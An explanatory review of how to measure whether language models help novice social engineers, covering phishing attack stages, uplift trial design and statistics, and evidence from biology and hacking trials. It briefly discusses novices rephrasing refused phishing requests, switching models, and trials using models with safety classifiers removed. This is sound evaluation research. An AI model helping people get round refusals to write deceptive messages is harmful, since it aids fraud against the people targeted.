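# How much do language models help novice social engineers? Uplift studies and their evidence

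## What the question is and what an attack involves

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, access or money, as in phishing emails, fake delivery texts and romance scams. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on request, and one worry is that they make deception easier, especially for people who are not good at it. The questions are how much more often an inexperienced person with a language model succeeds at deceiving someone than an equally inexperienced person without one, and how close the help brings them to an expert.

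Measuring how much language models help novice social engineers requires comparing novices who use a model with novices who don't. Most of the published evidence on AI and phishing comes from tests that involve no novices and instead compare messages written by a model with messages written by a skilled human.

### The terms

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives both narrow and wide definitions of *social engineering*. In the narrow ones, an attacker tricks someone into revealing information such as a password. The wider ones add unauthorised access and fraud. The wider sense is more useful here because in many scams the victim sends money without revealing a password.

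Phishing is social engineering by message. One definition in the NIST glossary describes authentic-looking but bogus emails that ask for information or direct the reader to a fake website. Attackers can use text messages and chats in the same way. Here phishing means sending the same deceptive message to many people, and spear phishing means tailoring a message to one recipient. IBM's *What is spear phishing?* explains that bulk phishing relies on reaching hundreds or thousands of recipients, while spear phishers target particular people who have access to something valuable. Spear phishing is rare but apparently does far more damage per message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails and is linked to 66% of data breaches. The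 estimate is a rough indication at best, because Barracuda sells email security and "linked to" can mean many things.

Uplift has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reviews several uses of the term. RAND, a US research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses it, and then to describe changes between model versions rather than changes in human performance. The paper prefers the neutral "treatment effect" because "uplift" implies in advance that AI access helps, which seems a fair objection. Here uplift means the difference in an outcome between people with AI access and comparable people without it. The difference can be zero or negative. For example, a beginner who trusts a bad AI draft may do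 worse than one who writes their own.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use a ratio instead:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If, to use invented numbers, unaided beginners deceive 2 recipients in 100 and beginners with a model deceive 6, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If the figures are 20 and 24, the difference is still 4 points but the ratio drops to 1.2, so a headline like "AI triples success" is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the unaided group deceives nobody, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for a new capability, and their example is a person with no knowledge of gene synthesis who asks a model how to make a virus. In social engineering, unaided beginners are unlikely to start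 at zero, because everybody has some practice at persuading people and clumsy scams sometimes work.

A model might help an attacker by raising the share of attempts that succeed (a success-rate gain) or by reducing the hours or money each attempt takes (a time and cost saving). Either can happen without the other.

A novice here is an attacker with no training or working experience in social engineering. A computer science student who has never sent a phishing email and a retired teacher who has never registered a web domain are both novices, but they would presumably get stuck in different places, so it matters whom a study recruited. The unaided arm of an uplift study is the group that works without a language model. Its members normally keep ordinary web search, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, because a real attacker without a chatbot would have it too. Without search in the unaided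 arm, the measured uplift would include help that a search engine already provides.

### One attack, from target to money

An attacker might want the password to somebody's work email or a transfer from their savings. The details vary widely, but most attacks follow roughly the same steps.

An attack begins with choosing a target. Bulk phishing involves little choice because the attacker only needs a long list of addresses. A spear phisher has to work out who holds the access or the money, which requires some understanding of how an organisation runs. An experienced fraudster has this understanding and a beginner mostly lacks it. A model can explain what a payroll department does, but it is much less clear whether it can identify the more trusting of two clerks.

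The attacker next researches the target's work and private life. This is slow by hand, but much of it can already be automated. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses, ran web searches on each one, and had a model write an email tailored to its owner, for about $0.03 per email. But university researchers built that pipeline. A beginner with only a chat window would have to do part of the work by hand or find a tool someone else had made.

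The attacker then needs a pretext, an invented identity and story that make the request look ordinary. Skill probably matters more here than in writing the message, because a pretext's success depends on whether it fits what the recipient expects. Models can produce many plausible stories, but someone still has to choose one.

The next step is writing the message, which nearly all the experiments study. A language model's help is easiest to see here, because an attacker who writes badly or works in a foreign language gets clean text at once. But a more convincing email could make some scams less efficient. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most credulous people answer and the scammers waste no time on people who would back out later.

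Some attacks end once the recipient follows a link, but others need a conversation, sometimes a long one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds an emotional bond over time and then steers the victim to a fraudulent investment platform. The scammer must stay in character, keep track of earlier messages and answer every doubt. All of this happens in text, which suits a language model (the same paper compared a model with a human operator over a week of chats). If beginners are weak at improvising when a victim becomes suspicious, a model could help them more here than with the opening email, and single-message experiments would miss that effect.

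Besides a persuasive message, the attacker needs somewhere for the victim to type the password, or an account that can receive the payment. IBM's *AI vs. manipulasi manusia*, the Indonesian edition of an article about a test by the company's own social engineers, reports that they usually spend about 16 hours on a phishing email, not counting the time to set up the infrastructure. A beginner who cannot build that infrastructure may be able to buy it. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile messaging scams based on Reddit data, cites evidence that one technology company in the Philippines provided internet domains to hundreds of thousands of scam platforms. Where such suppliers exist, a beginner needs less technical skill, but it matters more that they know whom to pay. Models that write code or operate software themselves can also take over some of the technical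 work.

Last, the attacker has to turn the stolen login or the transfer into spendable money before the victim or the bank reacts. This takes contacts, accounts and nerve, so a model that only writes text probably helps least with this step.

The steps form a chain, so the value of help with one step depends on how well the attacker can do the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of targets hand over a password and the attacker can turn one password in five into money. Then 2% of attempts make money. A model that doubles the share of targets who hand over a password raises that to 4%. A beginner who has no way to turn passwords into money earns nothing with or without the model, however good the emails are.

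Lukošiūtė and Swanda think something like this explains why phishing did not surge after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a steady rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a free domain service. They reason that if the loss of free domains can cut phishing that sharply, writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck.

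The inference about domains is good, but the one about models is weaker. The two authors acknowledge that adoption may just have been slow, and their figures stop in 2024, several generations of models ago. The figures also count only attacks that somebody noticed. A model that made each message more convincing could raise losses while the count stayed flat or even fell, since people mostly report what they recognise. Other data from the same period point the other way. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* finds a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask the recipient to reply. This is consistent with models making conversation take less effort, but the paper cannot distinguish human-written from model-written texts, so the only evidence for that explanation is the timing.

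The chain also affects what a study should count. The usual measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a test message. A click is a proxy outcome, measured in place of the harm researchers care about, which comes later in the chain. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that makes the case for also counting leaked credentials and how many people report the message.

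### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Most published studies compare AI alone with experts, or at least with experienced attackers. Each writes messages, and the researchers see which ones recipients fall for. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a typical case, sent 101 participants one of four kinds of email: ordinary scam emails as a control, phishing emails written by humans, phishing emails written by AI, and AI emails with human assistance. In the preprint of the same research, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the researchers themselves edited the AI's drafts, so the human-assisted emails were not the work of novices using a chatbot. In the phishing literature, "human in the loop" usually means this kind of editing by researchers.

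Some studies of AI alone do not measure behaviour. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people recruited online rated emails for suspiciousness. They found the model's spear-phishing emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection and, on average, slightly less suspicious than harmless emails. Participants did not have to decide whether to click, and the real phishing emails came from attackers of unknown skill.

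An uplift study compares novices who use a model with novices who don't. The uplift can't be inferred from how a model working alone compares with experts, as two made-up examples show. In the first, experts and the model each deceive 30% of recipients, while novices deceive 25% without the model and 27% with it. The model matches the experts, but the uplift is only 2 percentage points. In the second, experts deceive 40% and the model 20%, while novices deceive 5% without the model and 20% with it. The model deceives half as many recipients as the experts, but the uplift is 15 points. Novices may also get different results from a model than researchers do. They may ask for the wrong thing, run into refusals, or spoil a good draft, but they may also add local knowledge that the model lacked.

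Comparing assisted novices with experts shows whether the help closes the gap between them. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in the life sciences could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they used language models. Measuring uplift also requires knowing how similar people perform without the model.

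Confusion is most likely over what a study means by "human". *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 targets, compared messages written by GPT-4 alone with messages written by unaided student novices under time limits. The paper warns that these novices do not represent professional social engineers. KSL's news report on the Brigham Young University research, *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, gives the result as 28% for AI messages against 21% for human-written ones. It does not mention that the humans were beginners, so a reader could easily conclude that AI had beaten practised scammers.

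There appears to be no completed trial in which novices were randomly assigned to try to deceive real recipients with or without a language model. Such a trial would settle the question, but repeated searches up to October 2026 found none. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the nine entries in the table of public studies of language models on harmful tasks is about social engineering; eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, and one is a hacking challenge. The closest study is a laboratory exercise in *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), which randomly gave 30 inexperienced students either chatbots or ordinary internet access for a mock phishing task. All 15 chatbot users and 3 of the other 15 finished the task, but none of their messages were sent to a recipient.

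## What a trial of assisted novices would need

The student exercise in *Jailbreaking Generative AI* assigned novices at random, but a full trial would also need recipients, experts and many more participants. It would face several problems that researchers can ignore in a short laboratory exercise.

Such trials have no settled standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, noted that AI evaluation lacked standards for designing and reporting uplift studies. It referred researchers to two sets of guidelines from medicine, SPIRIT for a trial's protocol and CONSORT for reporting its results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has since offered 33 guidelines specifically for AI trials. Most are established practice in medicine, economics, psychology or software engineering, but the paper acknowledges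 that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies.

Two other sources draw more directly on experience of running studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, and many of their practical solutions would carry over to phishing.

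### The arms

A full trial has three necessary arms and two optional ones:

- novices with web search
- novices with web search and a language model
- experts without a model, such as professionals whom companies hire to run phishing tests on their staff
- experts with a model (optional)
- the model alone, apart from whoever sets it up (optional)

The difference between the first two arms is the uplift. The expert arm shows how close the assisted novices come to expert performance. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a rise from 12% to 20% means that novices now match experts or remain far behind.

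Experts with a model are worth including if the worry is that AI helps skilled attackers more than beginners. Testing that means comparing the model's effect on experts with its effect on novices, which according to the guidelines takes roughly four times the sample of a simple comparison. The model-alone arm shows what the novice contributes. If the model alone deceives 20% of recipients and assisted novices deceive 14%, the novices are making it less effective.

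The web-search arm is hard to set up because search engines now show AI-written summaries above the results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, and every chatbot they knew of, on both the participants' laptops and the network. That gives a clean comparison, but a real beginner in 2026 would see the summaries and could open a free chatbot. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues remarked that a control group always has some technology available, so a measured effect is always relative to that technology. A company deciding whether to release a new model would want to know what it adds to the models people already have. For the general question of how much language models help, the right comparison is still with no model at all, though it is becoming artificial.

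The arms should also differ only in access to the model. If the assisted novices work in an application with templates and a contact list while the others get only a browser, the trial measures the combined effect of the application and the model. The guidelines suggest giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off.

### Finding and assigning the novices

Hong and colleagues accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. A similar rule for social engineering would exclude anyone who has worked in security or sent phishing tests. People who have worked in telephone sales or recruitment are harder to classify, because they have persuaded strangers for a living but may never have sent a phishing email. One solution is to have each applicant write a scam message before the trial and have raters score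 it without knowing who wrote it.

That score is also useful for assigning people to arms. If participants chose their own arm, people who already like chatbots would choose the chatbot arm, and they might be better or worse at deception for unrelated reasons. Random assignment removes this problem on average, but in a small trial most of the persuasive people can still end up in one arm by chance. The guidelines therefore recommend measuring skill at the task and experience with AI beforehand, grouping people by both, and randomising within each group. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, though, and experts may also be older or more confident than the novices, so the comparison with them is descriptive, unlike the comparison between the two novice arms.

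Volunteers in a university study also probably have more scruples than criminals and less at stake. Payment helps to raise the stakes. Hong and colleagues paid an hourly rate plus a bonus for completing the protocol, and a phishing trial could pay a bonus for every recipient deceived. But Paskov and colleagues point out that stronger incentives also give the control group a reason to cheat. Cheating is easy here because anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot for a convincing email, so the trial would probably need supervised sessions on the researchers' own computers. The interviewees also suggested that, after the study, participants be allowed to admit to cheating without penalty.

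Even moderate cheating makes uplift much harder to detect. Suppose the true click rate is 12% without a model and 20% with one, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses a model and gets the full benefit. The control group's rate rises to 14%, and the measured uplift falls from 8 percentage points to 6. Detecting the smaller difference takes nearly twice as many recipients.

### Training, refusals and time

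A beginner who has never used a chatbot may get little out of one. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected such a beginner to get hardly any uplift at first, but thought they could quite possibly succeed after six months of practice. To address this, Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour introduction to language models before randomisation. Training only the assisted group would have mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the training. Four hours is still much less practice than a motivated scammer would get. Such a trial therefore estimates the effect on people who have just learned to use the models, and the effect on practised users could be larger.

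Researchers should decide before the trial how to handle refusals. Commercial models refuse some requests for phishing emails, and a novice may then give up, rephrase the request or try another model. Hong and colleagues used versions without the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This measures how much a model can help without those safeguards, which is relevant if attackers can bypass them or download a model that has none. A trial with the ordinary public version would instead measure the help a beginner gets today, which could be much less and could change during the study. One researcher preparing a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more often after an update. Researchers should keep to one model version if the provider allows it, and log every refusal whether or not it does.

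A short time limit can make a model's speed look like persuasiveness. Suppose an unaided novice needs three hours to produce a decent email and an assisted one needs 20 minutes. With a one-hour limit, the model appears to make people far better at deception, but with a full day the difference might disappear. Some of GPT-4's lead over the students in the Brigham Young pilot may be due to the time limit. It would be better for researchers to fix the number of recipients, allow generous time and log the hours, so that they can report any time saving separately. They also need to publish the limit. Another interviewee complained that the documents AI companies publish with their models often omit whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week.

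### Counting everyone who was assigned

Some participants will quit, some will never open the chatbot, and some will fail to send anything. Dropping them and comparing only the messages that were sent can reverse the result.

In a hypothetical trial, every assisted novice sends their messages, and 16% of the recipients click. In the unaided arm, half the novices give up, and the more capable half get clicks from 20% of their recipients. Across all the recipients assigned to each arm, the model raises the click rate from 10% to 16%, mostly because more novices finish the task. If the trial counted only messages sent, the model would appear to lower the rate from 20% to 16%, because the less capable novices would be missing from the unaided arm.

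This is why the guidelines make intention-to-treat the main analysis, which includes all participants in their assigned groups, whatever they went on to do. As a secondary check, researchers can estimate the effect for people who used the model as intended. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, a comparison of finished work alone would include the whole chatbot group but only three students from the other group, probably its most capable.

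Participants will know whether they have a model, and this can affect how hard they try. According to the guidelines, people without AI may lose heart or work harder to prove a point. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can keep the people who judge and analyse the outcomes from knowing who was in which arm. This is easier in phishing than in most fields, because software can record a click without anybody's judgement. Whether a click is the right outcome, and what recipients must agree to beforehand, are partly ethical questions. The guidelines call for researchers to name a single main outcome and register it publicly before the trial starts.

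### Attackers and their recipients

The trial randomises attackers but measures outcomes in the people they contact. If 33 novices each email 20 people, there are 660 outcomes, but they aren't all independent. One novice's 20 recipients all get messages from the same person, probably with the same pretext, and if the pretext is bad, most of them will ignore it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise clinics and then measure patients. They call each group of related people a cluster, and here each attacker's recipients form one.

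The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters, which here are attackers. At an ICC of 0, it makes no difference which attacker a recipient gets, and at an ICC of 1, each attacker fools either everybody or nobody. Intermediate values are easier to interpret as a spread of skill. If the average click rate is 12%, an ICC of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in attackers' true click rates. At an ICC of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 15 points, with many attackers close to zero and a few who are very good.

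The ICC determines the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the number of recipients a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of recipients per attacker. With m = 20, the design effect is 1.95 at an ICC of 0.05 and 4.8 at an ICC of 0.2. If researchers ignore a design effect of 4.8, a test that should have a 5% false-positive rate will have a rate of about 37%.

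In an invented example, researchers want to detect a rise in click rate from 12% to 20%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. They would need about 329 recipients per arm if all recipients were independent. With 20 recipients per attacker and an ICC of 0.05, each arm would need 329 × 1.95, or about 642 recipients, and therefore 33 attackers. At an ICC of 0.2, each arm would need about 1,580 recipients and 79 attackers.

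Since recipients are usually easier to find than attackers, the obvious idea is to have each attacker contact more people. This works at first and then stops working:

| Recipients per attacker | Attackers per arm at ICC 0.05 | Attackers per arm at ICC 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | 329 |
| 5 | 79 | 119 |
| 20 | 33 | 79 |
| 100 | 20 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 67 |

At an ICC of 0.2, going from 20 recipients per attacker to 1,000 saves 12 attackers and costs more than 65,000 extra recipients in each arm. The reason is visible if we rearrange the formula, writing n for the 329 independent recipients:

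attackers per arm = n × ICC + n × (1 − ICC) / m

Adding recipients per attacker shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first term. The number of attackers therefore can't fall below n × ICC, which is about 16.5 at an ICC of 0.05 and 66 at an ICC of 0.2. Testing one novice on a thousand recipients measures that novice's skill very precisely but doesn't show how good the next novice will be.

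Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, illustrate this limit with a trial of breastfeeding support. The trial had 20 midwifery teams available per arm, and the researchers hoped to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would take 385 women per arm if their outcomes were independent. At an ICC of 0.07, the higher of those seen in similar trials, it would need at least 27 teams per arm, so 20 would be too few no matter how many women took part. By the same calculation, a phishing trial with 15 novices per arm and an ICC of 0.2 can reach 80% power only if the model raises the click rate from 12% to about 30% or more, however many people each novice emails.

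Nobody planning a first trial would know the ICC. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20 for students in the same teaching group. I expect the ICC for phishing to be near the top of that range or above it if each novice sends one pretext to everybody, and lower if they write a new message for each person. The model could also change the ICC by making everyone's emails similar. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* notes that the required sample size is highly sensitive to the ICC, and that good estimates are hard to get at the planning stage. A pilot would help, though a small one would also estimate the ICC poorly.

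Researchers also have to guess how often unaided novices will succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the unaided group to complete their main task, but only 6.6% did, so the trial had much less statistical power than intended. If unaided novices in the phishing example got clicks from 4% of recipients instead of 12%, detecting the same proportional rise would take about 1,100 independent recipients per arm.

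The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to find a positive result by accident. In the example, this raises the number of attackers per arm from 33 to 55 at the lower ICC, and from 79 to 134 at the higher one. That seems like a lot of people to add to a trial that is already hard to run. Running the trial with a registered plan and a threshold of 0.05, then replicating it, might be a better use of the same people.

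Recipients also need to be assigned at random, or one novice could get a list of security engineers and another a list of trusting retirees. This makes the trial less realistic, because choosing a target is part of the attack. One compromise is to give each novice a random pool of people and let them choose whom to contact. People in the same office may also warn each other, so one novice's clumsy email can put recipients on guard against the other novices' emails. Drawing recipients from many separate workplaces reduces this problem.

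Clustering also affects the other arms. Suppose 22% of recipients click on messages written by ten experts, and the ICC is 0.2. Even with unlimited recipients, the 95% confidence interval for the click rate of experts in general runs from about 11% to 33%. If one expert writes all the human messages, the study has a single cluster and can't separate expertise from that person's talent. A model-alone arm built on one prompt has the same weakness, since it tests the prompt as much as the model.

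*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a test run with volunteers, that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It holds that these studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. There is a strong case for this approach when each participant takes weeks and few finish. Chat logs would also be valuable in a phishing trial, because they show whether the model supplied the pretext or just corrected the spelling. But a good description of 15 people can't establish whether their success was luck, and phishing produces far more outcomes per participant than laboratory biology does, which makes hypothesis tests more practical. As Paskov and colleagues note, AI developers have also committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluations, so someone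 has to decide whether the uplift is large enough to matter.

### Three ways to state the uplift

Suppose the trial is over and we know the success rates of unaided novices, assisted novices and unaided experts. The difference between the assisted and unaided rates is the absolute uplift, and their ratio is the relative uplift. The expert arm allows a third measure:

share of the gap closed = (assisted rate − unaided rate) / (expert rate − unaided rate)

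Within a single trial all three rank models in the same order, because every model faces the same unaided novices and the same experts. Disagreement arises when the models come from separate trials. This is the usual situation, since testing a new model means recruiting new people. Here are three invented models, each from its own trial:

| Model | Unaided novices | Assisted novices | Experts | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Gap closed |
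|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 9% | 33% | 6 points | 3.0 | 20% |
| B | 20% | 32% | 50% | 12 points | 1.6 | 40% |
| C | 12% | 20% | 22% | 8 points | 1.7 | 80% |

Any of the three models could be described in a headline as the most dangerous, because Model A has the largest relative uplift, Model B has the largest absolute uplift, and Model C closes the largest share of the gap.

Absolute uplift is the closest measure of harm. If attackers send as many messages as before, model B adds 120 victims per thousand recipients and model A adds 60. Relative uplift is more common in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists relative uplifts of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in one trial, and 4.16 for novices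 using various models in another. The first two figures are comparable, but the third comes from different people doing different tasks, so it doesn't show that those models helped more.

The share of the gap closed shows whether novices now perform like experts, but it is the least stable of the three measures. It is meaningless if experts do no better than novices, and if they do only slightly better, small changes in either group's rate change it greatly. Model C's 80% is based on a gap of 10 points. With ten experts and an ICC of 0.2, the uncertainty about the expert rate alone is larger than that gap.

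The safest course is to publish the three underlying rates with their confidence intervals and let readers calculate whichever measure they need. The guidelines also offer a template for the main claim, which names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. With invented figures, the claim for a phishing trial might read: "Among adults with no experience of social engineering, a week's access to a given model raised the click rate by 8 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14) compared with web search alone."

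## Trials with novices in biology and hacking

Researchers have run trials in biology and hacking that come close to the design described above. Participants did not have to deceive anyone, so the results are only indirect evidence about phishing. The trials are more useful for designing a social engineering trial, which would face many of the same problems.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices do the laboratory work for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and split the work into five tasks. Of the 153 novices, 76 had internet access only, and 77 also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that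 included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people (6.6%) did this with the internet alone and four (5.2%) with a model. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

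The individual tasks are more informative. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and model | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
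| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. The strongest result is for growing cells (p = 0.059), where model users succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on this task was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but that comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out after randomisation.

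DNA assembly went differently because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Model users made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

Successes were rare, so Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimate that a language model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is roughly an 85% chance that the models helped at all, and a gain much above 2.6 times is unlikely. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so the figure is better used as a starting assumption for the next trial than as a finding.

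Results differed for computer-based biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet, but on eight sets of tasks that people can do at a desk. Novices with a model could match or beat experts on these tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that the main barrier for untrained people in biology is often a lack of skill, not knowledge, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report of a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. For example, a chatbot can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but the novice still has to carry out the steps by hand.

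### How a floor hides gains

In the laboratory trial, success on the main outcome was so rare in both groups that even a real improvement would have been hard to detect (a floor effect).

Suppose a task has five steps, and an unaided novice has a 50% chance of getting through each one, so about 3% of novices finish. A model that raises the chance to 70% on only the first two steps roughly doubles the share who finish, to 6%. With 77 people per group, about two would finish without the model and about five with it, a difference that could easily be luck. But the number who get past the second step would rise from about 19 to about 38, and luck would very rarely produce a gap that large.

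The example assumes that the extra people who reach the third step are as able as the rest. They may be less able, since they needed the model to get that far, so more of them may then fail. A large gain on the early steps can therefore disappear by the end.

Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead at every step except the final one of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counts towards the first four, so a few persistent people can create a lead at many steps. A fairer analysis treats the furthest step each person reached as a single result. In that analysis, the probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

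Researchers running a phishing trial could similarly record whether each novice found a usable pretext, sent the message, got a click and obtained a password. They would still have to choose one of these as the main outcome beforehand.

To avoid a floor effect, researchers must estimate a task's difficulty well, and the estimates here were poor. Besides overestimating the internet group, Hong and colleagues expected 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters also predicted far too much success, at 12.0% for the internet group and 27.0% for the model group. At the internet group's real success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Yet growing cells, which many people thought would require personal teaching, was easier than expected. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests,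 and they suggest larger pilots for future trials. Experts are probably bad at judging what beginners will find hard because they no longer notice the steps they find easy themselves.

The participants weren't reliable judges of the models either. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users came to think the models helped them less, while people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier users didn't do measurably better at growing cells, although this comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. I would put even less weight on participants' impressions in a phishing trial, since the sender of an email doesn't see how the recipient reacts.

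### Hacking challenges

Hacking is easier to study than laboratory biology because researchers can use capture-the-flag challenges. These are practice systems with deliberate weaknesses, and participants prove they have succeeded by finding a hidden password or file.

*Hacking with AI*, from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes an early week-long experiment from June 2023. Three of the four participants had no coding experience. They worked through two series of puzzles, using either ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) or Google Search for each level.

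ChatGPT made it much faster to find basic commands, but it misled people on harder levels. When it reversed a 30-character string in one case, it put 25 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. One participant followed a wrong path for more than an hour because ChatGPT gave an incorrect value. Four people are far too few to measure uplift, but the experiment showed that beginners often can't tell when a model is wrong, a problem that reappeared two years later in the DNA assembly task.

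In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of Llama 3 405B, a model made by Meta, with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems. The other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts, so they probably knew much more about computers than most beginners. Everyone first spent an hour on a challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama.

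With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack (a relative increase) and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

The bigger problem is that everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved in the second hour simply through practice. Wan and colleagues also mention effects that would have reduced the improvement. Some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. The design can't separate any of this from the effect of the model.

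Giving half the participants the model first would balance out the effect of practice. In a phishing trial, comparing each attacker with themselves also removes much of the variation between attackers that makes large trials necessary. But people who start with the model may remember its pretexts and reuse them when they work alone, which would make the unaided condition look better than it should. Using separate groups avoids this but requires more participants.

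RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on 157 participants, half with AI access and half without. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack.

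On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so the floor effect appeared again. Most estimates of uplift in completing whole chains were not statistically significant.

The gap between 18 and 5 points fits the idea that AI helps beginners most, but 157 participants are too few to compare the two effects reliably. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if many of them could finish the easiest chain unaided.

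Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The speed figures are also subject to selection bias because they cover only people who finished. If the unaided finishers were the most capable novices, and AI helped some weaker ones finish too, the figures understate how much time a typical novice would save. A phishing trial that timed only successful attacks would have the same problem.

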